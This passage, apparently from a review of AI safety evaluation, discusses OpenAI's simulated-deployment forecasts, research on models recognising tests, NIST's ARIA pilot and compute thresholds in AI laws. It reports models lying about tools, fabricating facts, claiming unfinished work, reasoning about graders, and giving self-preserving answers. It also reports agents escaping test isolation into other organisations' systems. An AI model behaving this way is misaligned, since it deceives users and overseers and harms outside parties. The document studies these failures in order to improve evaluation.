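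Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, says the new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities still follow an exponential trend, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

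Longer tasks should reduce the problem at the top of the old suite. More open-ended tasks address the criticism that the old ones are too tidy, but they require people or other judges to decide what counts as success. A horizon that combines both kinds of task would depend on the mix. If a model can do 40-hour coding tasks but fails at one-hour tasks that need judgment, how long a task takes people no longer predicts the model's success well. Separate results for the two kinds would then be more informative.

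METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also looks for evidence of faster research inside a company. It draws on confidential data, which can show effects that no benchmark captures. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't recompute METR's conclusions under different assumptions, as they did with the time horizon.

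## Checks of pre-release results against deployed systems

The most direct way to check whether a pre-release metric predicts behaviour in use is to compare its results with records of what the model does after release. Few such comparisons exist, because developers hold those records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between models' performance in pre-release tests and their behaviour in the real world. It identifies three limitations of current tests: many benchmarks don't measure what they are meant to, good scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use, and nobody can anticipate every way a general-purpose system will fail.

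In one study, models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Such cases show that a gap exists, but not how far off a particular metric is. Finding that out requires predicting a rate before release and measuring the same rate afterwards.

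### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI researchers have made the largest attempt so far to check pre-release results against a deployed system. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. A language model then graded the replies for misbehaviour. If 20 in 100,000 replies invent a tool's result, the forecast for that behaviour is 20 per 100,000. After the newer model's release, the same language model graded its real replies to test the forecast.

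The method avoids the mismatch in prevalence weighting, because a single random sample of conversations supplies both the failures and their frequency.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four reasoning models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, eleven of which concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine include inventing facts, lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that isn't done.

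For nine of the content categories, the simulation could be compared with Challenging Prompts, one of OpenAI's usual pre-release tests. That test uses real prompts selected because they made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 failed on 6.7% of the prompts about sexual content, but only about 0.11% of its replies in production contained disallowed sexual content. A test of this kind can't directly predict how often a behaviour will occur, but it could still predict whether the behaviour will become more or less common.

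The simulation did this better when the real change was large. Where a production rate changed by at least 1.5 times from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction in 92% of cases and Challenging Prompts in 54%. Over all 20 categories, with the same cut-off, the simulation was right 84% of the time. The published results for the nine shared categories also allow other comparisons:

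| Changes counted | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| The same, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Rate changed by less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change every time. This is a weakness of saturated tests, but extremism alone accounts for much of the difference between 92% and 54%. For small changes, neither method did much better than chance.

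The cut-off of 1.5 also refers to the actual change, which a developer doesn't know before release. Of the 27 cases, the simulation predicted a change of about 1.5 times or more in 12, and it was right in 10 of those. This is probably a fairer guide to how much a developer can trust a forecast, and it is still a good result.

A forecast can get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. For GPT-5.2, the simulation predicted that unsafe help with self-harm would fall from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies. The real rate fell from 5.5 to 5.0, so the prediction counts as correct on direction.

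### Forecasts no better than the old rates

The simulation did worse against a simple baseline, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than this baseline, but the results did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, though its average score was slightly worse.

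These are some of the successes and failures, in incidents per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, production | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
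| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This occurred about 21 times as often as the simulation predicted, and the old model's rate would have been a much better guess. But anyone relying on old rates would have missed the threefold rise in lying about tools, which the simulation predicted almost exactly.

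The simulation's forecasts improved on the old rates mainly in categories where the rate changed substantially. They were closer to the actual rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine more stable categories. A developer can't know in advance which rates will change this much, but a large predicted change is a good reason to investigate before release.

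Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs from three releases. Fabricated facts are about 70 times as common as extremist content, so any method that separates common behaviours from rare ones will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old rates.

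The registered test used a different score. If θ is the real rate and p the predicted one, the loss per reply is:

loss = −(θ × log p + (1 − θ) × log(1 − p))

The loss is lowest when p equals θ, but the same proportional error adds more to the loss when the behaviour is common. Compared with a perfect forecast, the 21-fold error on calculator hacking adds 0.0007 to the loss, while the 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts adds 0.0010. If fabricated facts alone had been left out, the simulation would have had a lower average loss than the old rates. The result therefore depends heavily on a few common behaviours, and a large error on a rare and dangerous behaviour would barely change a metric built this way.

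The history of the analysis further weakens the evidence, although OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it. The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The original forecasts, the only ones made entirely before release, did not significantly beat either the old rates (p = 0.64) or Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13).

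The team later found two mistakes. It had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, an error that favoured the simulation. Correcting it raised the p-value for the comparison with old rates from 0.20 to 0.66. Correcting an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates raised the p-value for the comparison with those estimates from 0.006 to 0.047. Williams and colleagues say that this result should not count as confirmation, because the second correction was also made after the outcomes were known.

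### Test environment and user requests

A forecast can miss because the simulation runs the model differently from the real product, or because people bring different requests to the new model. To separate the two, the team ran GPT-5.4 once more after its release, on openings from GPT-5.4's own conversations. If S is the misbehaviour rate in that extra run, the error splits into two factors:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / S) × (S / forecast)

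The first factor compares the same model on the same kind of requests inside and outside the simulation, so it isolates the effect of the test environment. The second compares two simulations that differ only in where the openings came from, so it isolates the effect of the change in requests. Suppose the forecast is 9 per 100,000, S is 6 and the real rate is 12. The environment made the forecast too low by a factor of 2, and the old requests made it too high by a factor of 1.5. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is only a quarter below the real rate and can look accurate despite both.

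The test environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues estimate that their worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold if they had perfectly copied the production environment. They suspect that their sampling pipeline differed from the one used in production, and they say they have since fixed it. As in the scaffold experiments, software around the model changed the result. The explanation is plausible for calculator hacking, which depends on a browser tool, but only forecasts for a later release can show whether the fix worked.

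The small effect of changing requests is reassuring only for similar products, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive models in the same chat service. If a new model could suddenly control people's computers, users would ask it for different things, and old conversations would contain few examples of those requests. Williams and colleagues say their results don't show robustness to such a jump in capability.

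Misbehaviour rates also change after release. The median variation while a model was in production was larger than the median change from one model to the next, though system prompt updates may explain part of the variation in production. A single rate for a model is therefore an average over weeks that may differ considerably.

### Whose conversations count

The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, business accounts, the API, employees, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and every conversation with an attached file. People planning something harmful may well prefer temporary chats, and companies that build products on the model use the API. The rates describe a large part of ordinary ChatGPT use, but not the use of OpenAI's models in general.

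The simulation also generates only one reply per conversation. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. This result may hold for chat but not for agents, which can make hundreds of tool calls that each depend on the last.

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex. They then showed a second model a real record and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator, and 49.5% of the time, close to pure guessing, when the simulator could consult the original record, a copy of the code from the same date, past tool responses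 and read-only network services.

This is promising, but the simulator and the model used to detect it both used GPT-5.4, so they may have the same blind spots. A record can also look realistic without giving an accurate misbehaviour rate.

OpenAI chose the categories, wrote the grading instructions, ran the simulation and counted the outcomes for its own models. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison consistent, but a behaviour that the grader misses both times goes undetected. Outsiders can't repeat the main analysis, because the conversations are private.

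Outside auditors can run a rougher version of this check with public data. Researchers tested this by replaying 100,000 conversations from *WildChat*, a public collection of ChatGPT logs from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. Most outsiders would not see the model's reasoning, and hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though chance could explain the difference. An outside auditor could use this method to spot large changes, but not to check whether a company's reported rate is right.

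### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness may be another cause of the gap. A model can recognise that it is being tested, it can say so, and it can act differently because of it. These three don't have to go together, and only the last makes a test misleading. If a model recognises a share w of test cases, its measured failure rate is:

measured rate = w × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − w) × (rate when it does not)

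Suppose a model recognises 75% of test cases as tests, and gives harmful answers to 2% of those and 10% of the rest. The test would measure a harmful-answer rate of 4%, but the rate would be 10% in a deployment that never looks like a test. If recognising a test doesn't change the model's behaviour, the result is accurate even when the model recognises every test case. Evaluators therefore need to know both how often models recognise tests and how much this changes their behaviour, but most measurements cover only the first.

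Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each finished transcript and judged whether it came from a test. A monitor looked for statements in the reasoning that the model was in an alignment test (a test of whether it pursues unwanted goals or cheats). A second monitor looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone is overseeing or grading the model.

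| Measure | Traditional tests | Simulated deployment | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judged to be a test | 98.9–100% | at most about 14% | 5.38% |
| Says it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | at most about 0.05% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | at most about 0.3% | 0.12% |

The middle column follows from the statement that all three simulated rates were within 2.6 times the production rates. Using real conversations seems to remove most of the clues that a transcript is a test. The copy of the model that judged the transcripts relied largely on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the production transcripts it mistook for tests came from people informally testing ChatGPT or asking for help with schoolwork.

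The simulation rarely looked like a test to the model, but its estimate of the rate of calculator hacking was still off by a factor of 21. Developers who make a test less recognisable still have to copy the product's tools and settings.

### Saying so is a poor measure

The first of the three measures shows that a model can identify a test when asked, which doesn't prove that it noticed while it was working. Statements in the model's reasoning are made during the task, but a model may notice a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When the Institute's testers asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the share of cases in which the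 model raised the possibility of a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a reader who saw only that figure would conclude that the newer model was less aware.

In OpenAI's production data, statements that the model suspected a test fell from 10.3 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 2.2 for GPT-5.4. The newer model may have suspected a test less often, or it may only have stated its suspicion less often.

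Models' statements about being tested also vary in confidence. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that a preview version of Opus 4.5 was occasionally unsure whether it was in a safety evaluation but rarely convinced of it. Counting every mention of testing as awareness would overstate how often the model believed it was being tested.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in the internal activity of six open-weight models. In each model, they found a signal that distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. Prompt by prompt, this signal correlated only weakly with stated awareness (never above 0.19), and at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. The test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from *WildChat*,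 so part of the signal may reflect differences in topic and style.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows which prompts a model actually classifies as tests. To address this, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal activity before it appeared.

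The trained model is an imperfect stand-in. Without a system prompt, it added the symbol to 90.8% of answers on the general-knowledge test MMLU, but to none on the harmful requests of HarmBench, the kind of test that matters for safety. It seems to react mainly to exam questions. That should have made its awareness easy to detect, so the failure of all three families of methods is a bad sign for certifying that a frontier model hasn't noticed a test.

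### Acting differently because of it

The simplest experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) did this with a task that measures how much models' own values bias their answers. A note at the start of each prompt said that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. In almost all models, the note lowered the measured bias and raised stated awareness of being tested. This shows that being told about a test can change behaviour. But the note also implies that the model should be careful, so its effect may be larger than the effect of a model's own suspicion that it is being tested.

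Other researchers instead use steering, which changes the model's internal activity. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), steering a Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters towards awareness lowered its rate of self-preserving answers from 56.7% to 39.9%. Steering it away from awareness left the rate nearly unchanged. Without steering, only 0.8% of the model's answers contained words that suggest awareness, so there may have been little awareness to remove. This suggests that awareness did not make the ordinary test result misleading, though it could have.

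The words themselves can't explain most of the 16.8-point fall, because their frequency rose only to 5.2%. Either the model became aware without saying so, or the steering changed its answers in some other way.

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) investigated such other routes by comparing the sentences in which a model says it is being tested with the rest of its reasoning. They picked out the 5,000 neurons (individual units inside the network) whose activity differed most between the two. Stated awareness initially ranged from 12.6% to 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark. Holding those neurons at their usual level in the rest of the reasoning cut it to at most 1.4%, while changing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

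In one of the models, QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell. This is weak evidence that the model had refused because it knew it was being tested, since refusals fell even in runs where it had never mentioned a test, and its statements about being tested explained only 4–10% of the decrease. Many of the 5,000 neurons also contribute directly to refusing. When Feng and colleagues left that contribution intact and changed everything else, about half of the lost refusals came back, while stated awareness stayed low.

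About half of the fall came from interfering directly with the model's refusals. If the shares add up, roughly 40% remains for other causes, which could include unspoken awareness. The experiment weakens earlier steering results, because those studies usually couldn't show whether steering had changed what the model believed about the situation or had only made it refuse less.

Experiments that edit models' written reasoning have produced mixed results. Donnelly and colleagues summarise one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which similar edits had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. They also cite work in which steering models towards awareness of being tested changed their behaviour in different directions, depending on the model. A correction factor for evaluation awareness,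 such as adding 10% to every measured failure rate, would therefore have no basis.

There is strong evidence that models can recognise many tests, and good evidence that an explicit statement or a strong push can change their behaviour. The evidence on how much spontaneous recognition distorts current models' safety scores is much weaker. Some evaluators already treat high awareness as disqualifying. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Declining is sensible when the alternative is publishing a reassuring score, since a model that hides bad behaviour in tests would get the same score as a safe one. Bad behaviour that a test finds despite high awareness is harder to dismiss.

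### Tests with people

Evaluators without access to production logs can still watch people use a system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tried this in a pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme (NIST, 2025). It tested applications on three chatbot tasks: discussing television series without spoilers, planning meals around dietary restrictions, and giving accurate travel advice. Spoilers stood in for confidential or dangerous information, so that testers could try to extract them without risk.

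Each application went through scripted prompts, red teaming (people trying to make it break its rules) and field testing, in which people used it as they might in real life. Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues, and the red teamers and field testers also answered questionnaires. NIST combined the answers in its Contextual Robustness Index, which is meant to show how well an application keeps up its performance in varied real-world circumstances. It runs from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. The report gives three examples:

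| | Travel advice (application A) | TV spoilers (application B) | Meal planning (application C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application and task. Within a column, the results vary widely with the kind of test. Scripted prompts made the travel and television applications look less risky than field testing did, but made the meal planner look more than twice as risky. Differences between the questionnaires don't explain this, since the same pattern appears in the five annotation items that the scripted and field tests share.

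The small number of prompts may explain this, since a few unusual ones can easily dominate a score. The television script had three prompts, the travel script five and the meal script eight. The meal prompts were all about hamburgers and hot dogs, and one asked for a recipe that was "the more raw, the better".

In all three examples, the overall score equals the highest of the three test scores. This is cautious because a good result in one kind of test can't offset a bad one in another. It also means that the meal planner's overall score of 6.30 depends entirely on eight scripted prompts, while a plain average would give it 4.16. A buyer would learn more from the three separate scores than from the overall score.

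NIST presents the pilot as a demonstration and is still working on ways to show the uncertainty of the scores. The field testers were closer to real users than a script is, but they were following instructions in an arranged session and didn't have their own reasons for asking. They might not notice a wrong travel time, for example, because they never had to make the trip.

### Benchmarks without feedback

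People who build public safety benchmarks seldom learn whether their scores predict anything. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of such benchmarks, most of them in industry, between November 2025 and January 2026. The developers often did not know how others were using their benchmarks, or whether anyone was. One had published a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether model developers had adopted it. He had planned to keep improving it but gave up for lack of feedback.

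Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He assumes that published prompts soon end up in training data, and estimates an expiry date for each dataset. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and did not plan to, mostly because of the cost and the lack of incentives. All five knew that what counts as harm and what people ask for can change. One mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs, which an older test set would not contain.

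Those who worked in industry did not use published benchmarks to decide whether their own products were safe. They relied on red teaming, user logs and user feedback, and constantly revised their internal tests. This is probably the better way to assess a single product, but outsiders rarely see the methods or results. The public therefore gets benchmark scores that few people check against real use, without the internal results that would show how well those scores reflect it.

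The interviewers recruited the five participants largely through their own contacts, so the interviews can't show how common these experiences are. Still, they explain how a benchmark can stay in use long after its prompts have stopped resembling real requests. Li and colleagues suggest that a body such as NIST could collect information about how companies use benchmarks and share it with benchmark developers. It would help even more if companies reported how well a benchmark had predicted their production rates, as OpenAI did for Challenging Prompts.

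### When a test reaches live systems

In several incidents in 2026, agents in security evaluations that developers believed were isolated reached live systems belonging to other organisations. Evaluators usually assume that a model's actions in a test won't affect anything outside it.

An evaluation of this kind has become an unplanned deployment. Its score measures how well the agent did on the assigned task and leaves out the harm done outside it. The score may also be an inaccurate measure of performance on the task, because an agent that can reach the internet may find answers or tools that the designers meant to withhold. As with the cheating in METR's tests, someone has to read the logs to find out what the agent did.

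Evaluation awareness could make such an incident worse. A model that believes a live system is part of a test might attack it because it expects no real harm. Evaluators therefore can't rely on that belief to prevent harm. They need to check the isolation before running the model, and they should state in the published result which connections were open.

### What production data cannot show

Even perfect records of real use provide little information about rare events. If a model causes a catastrophe once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. A 95% chance would require simulating about 30 million. A service with 100 million conversations a day would average ten cases daily.

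A search for new kinds of misbehaviour may miss one that appears only once in the sample. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find any that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. If so, it could rule out new behaviours that occur more often than about once in 35,000 replies. They found none in GPT-5.4, and they report that the same search would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. To rule out a behaviour that occurs once in 10 million replies by the same standard, they would need about 200 million conversations.

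One suggestion is to sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Suppose that one conversation in 10 million ends in a catastrophic failure, and that all of these failures happen in the 0.1% of conversations that concern dangerous biology. The failure rate within that group is one in 10,000, so a sample of 100,000 such conversations would contain about ten failures. Finding as many by sampling from all conversations would take about 100 million. Multiplying the rate measured in the group by 0.001 gives the rate for the whole service. This method depends on knowing which kinds of conversation produce failures. If half of the failures occur in conversations that look like ordinary chemistry homework, the estimate will be half of the true rate. And if a new model can do something that no earlier model could, old conversations may include none that would lead it to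 do so.

A low failure rate in production also depends on who tries to misuse the model. If only one user in a million wants help with a weapon, and that user gives up after two refusals, the logs will look almost the same for a model that withstands a determined expert and for one that fails on the third attempt. Red teaming can tell the two models apart. Ordinary traffic shows how often failures happen under present conditions, which could change within days if someone publishes a new attack.

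Counts of bad replies give an insult the same weight as a working plan for an attack. They also leave out what happens after the conversation, because the logs rarely show whether a user followed dangerous medical advice or whether code with a hidden flaw went into a hospital's software.

Some harms may never appear as a bad reply. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many serious failures build up across several components or over long periods. A false statement stored in an agent's memory can influence its work weeks later, and people who get a long run of good answers may stop checking them. Grading single replies, as the deployment simulation does, would miss both examples, because each reply could look fine to a grader who sees only that conversation. The paper is a perspective without new data, so it doesn't show how common such failures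 are.

Finally, production data about a new model arrives only after people start using it. A developer can release a model, measure a minor habit such as asking for needless confirmation, and then correct it, but with a failure that could kill many people, the first case in the logs would come too late. Developers therefore still need tests that deliberately provoke severe failures before release, even though the failure rates in those tests don't predict how often the failures will happen in use.

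## Evidence from laws and company safety policies

Once a law or company policy attaches a consequence to a number, the number can lose its value as evidence in three ways. Legislators can change the rule, so the same score leads to a different decision. Developers can try to improve the score rather than the property it is meant to measure. The technology can also change until the number is a poor indicator of danger. Training-compute thresholds, which are based on the number of operations used to train a model, are the best case for studying all three because several laws already rely on them.

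### A new test in New York

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, regulates developers of the most advanced AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the original version applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation. Hochul objected that the bill was not specific enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that on March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that bring the Act into line with California's law.

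The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, now uses revenue to decide which developers count as large. Most duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose group had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with annual revenue of $50 million that has spent $150 million on computation for such a model would have been a large developer under the first version, but isn't under the second. The amendment newly covers a company with revenue of $2 billion that has spent only $80 million on computation for such a model.

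The original Act also covered models trained to imitate a frontier model. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* says this clause applied to models with similar capabilities whose computation cost more than $5 million. The amended definition has no such clause, so an imitation whose computation cost $10 million is no longer covered, even though the model hasn't changed. The maximum fine for a first violation also fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. These changes were made before the Act's effective date of January 1, 2027.

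### Working to the number

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers try to use it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more pressure people face to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor.

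Goodhart's law and Campbell's law could both apply to compute thresholds. Computation and capability have risen together partly because developers bought as much computation as would improve their models. If duties start at 10^26 operations, a developer can stop at 9.9 × 10^25 and spend the rest of its budget on better data. Its count would be accurate but a weaker indicator of capability than before, as Goodhart's law predicts. If a developer left some training runs out of its count, that would be an example of Campbell's law.

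No AI developer is publicly known to have done either to escape a compute threshold, and there is no documented case of a developer optimising for another safety metric because a law depended on it. The closest precedent comes from chip export controls. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data. Nvidia then sold a version of its A100 chip with connections slow enough to comply, and a year later the government changed the criteria to cover that version.

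The lack of cases may reflect weak incentives. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue at which its main duties begin, and most of those duties consist of publishing documents. Few companies would give up a better model to avoid the fine or the paperwork. A licensing requirement or a ban above a threshold would be a stronger test of Goodhart's law. Evasion would also be hard to detect, because developers rarely publish their exact counts.

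The three state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework that sets their own capability thresholds, and then to comply with it. The penalty for non-compliance also gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because a developer can hardly break a promise of "appropriate" testing but can be caught breaking a promise to hold back any model with a refusal rate below 95%.

### The thresholds in December 2026

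| Law | Training computation | Who has the main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Every provider of such a model, unless it successfully contests its classification | Since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Same | From January 2027 |
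| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Same | From January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

The European threshold works differently from the American ones. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (wording as of July 27, 2026), a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Providers can contest this, but they have to show from the model's capabilities that it doesn't present such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

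The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes the training-compute threshold in its definition of a frontier model, and the other two states copied it. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model in any of the three states, however dangerous it is. In the EU, the Commission can correct such an omission on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

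### How fast capabilities get cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is:

computation needed = C / r^t

The table starts from C = 10^25 and applies four published or intermediate rates.

| Yearly reduction | Needed after two years | Cost after two years, if €30 million at first | Time on one graphics card after two years | Time for a tenfold reduction |
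|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 | €2 million | 350 years | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^23 | €490,000 | 88 years | 15 months |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^22 | €69,000 | 12 years | 10 months |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^21 | €4,900 | 11 months | 7 months |

The starting cost is an assumption. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. The cost column also assumes that the same money buys 1.3 times as much computation each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites this estimate from the research group Epoch AI. The graphics card in the table sustains 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what a very good consumer card could do. The last column shows how long a capability that first takes 10^26 operations would stay above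 the European threshold.

Matching a model at the threshold two years later would still take a company's budget at the slowest rate, but only a year on one good graphics card at the fastest. Nobody knows very precisely which rate is right.

The rate of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied pre-training, the main phase in which a language model learns from text. Other estimates seem to agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Epoch AI's estimate that the computation needed halves about every eight months, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year, and an estimate of about 3 times a year based on open models and hardware prices. But one is a statistical estimate, one a guess and one a calculation from prices, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three measurements of the same thing would be.

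*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different method and estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of about 3.5 a year. It attributes to efficiency whatever growth in METR's time horizons more computation can't explain. An advantage of this method is that it includes improvements made after pre-training. However, the 95% interval runs from about 1.9 to 37, and the time horizons themselves are uncertain.

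The rates of 16 and 60 come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on risks from advanced AI. They describe catch-up progress, or how much less computation a later developer needs to match what someone else has already achieved. The title uses 60, but the median of the slopes is 16. The author expects a rate of 20 for the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Over two years, that interval would put the computation needed between 2.5 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^20.

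Commenters on the full post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, dispute the figure. One accepts that the resources needed to reach a given benchmark score plausibly fall by a factor of 16 to 26 a year, though that may be slightly high. But the commenter thinks this overstates catch-up progress, partly because newer models are more likely to have been trained with benchmarks in mind. Such training also makes safety benchmarks hard to interpret. Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, does agree that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up progress.

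The rate of 6 is an intermediate value. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computation needed falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. Direct comparisons of models are no more precise. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the yearly gain in capability at a fixed amount of computation ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on the paper's scale. Comparing models released close together can produce extreme yearly rates. If a model needed a fifth of the computation of one released a month earlier, the yearly rate would be 5^12, or about 244 million.

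The formula also assumes that efficiency improves equally for large and small training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that past improvements have mostly favoured large runs. If so, the lower rows of the table probably overstate the effect of efficiency gains, because a method that saves a lot of computation at 10^25 operations may save little at 10^21. The paper adds that a long shortage of computation could push researchers towards methods that suit small runs, so a strict limit on computation might speed up progress on those methods.

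Even the slowest rate matters for a regulator. At an annual rate of r, any capability that first appears at less than r times the threshold will be available below the threshold within a year. A regulator who reviews the threshold annually would need a safety margin of 3 times at the rate in the first row and 16 times at the rate in the third. If the review and the new law together take two years, the margins become 9 times and 256 times.

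### Should the threshold go up or down?

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments have to lower a threshold if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. It also predicts that limits on computation will eventually become infeasible if progress continues, for example if a single consumer graphics card becomes enough to train such a model.

The laws mostly aim instead to keep singling out the most advanced models. The Commission may amend its threshold for this purpose. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definition so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the leading developers use more computation every year, the threshold will have to rise to meet this aim.

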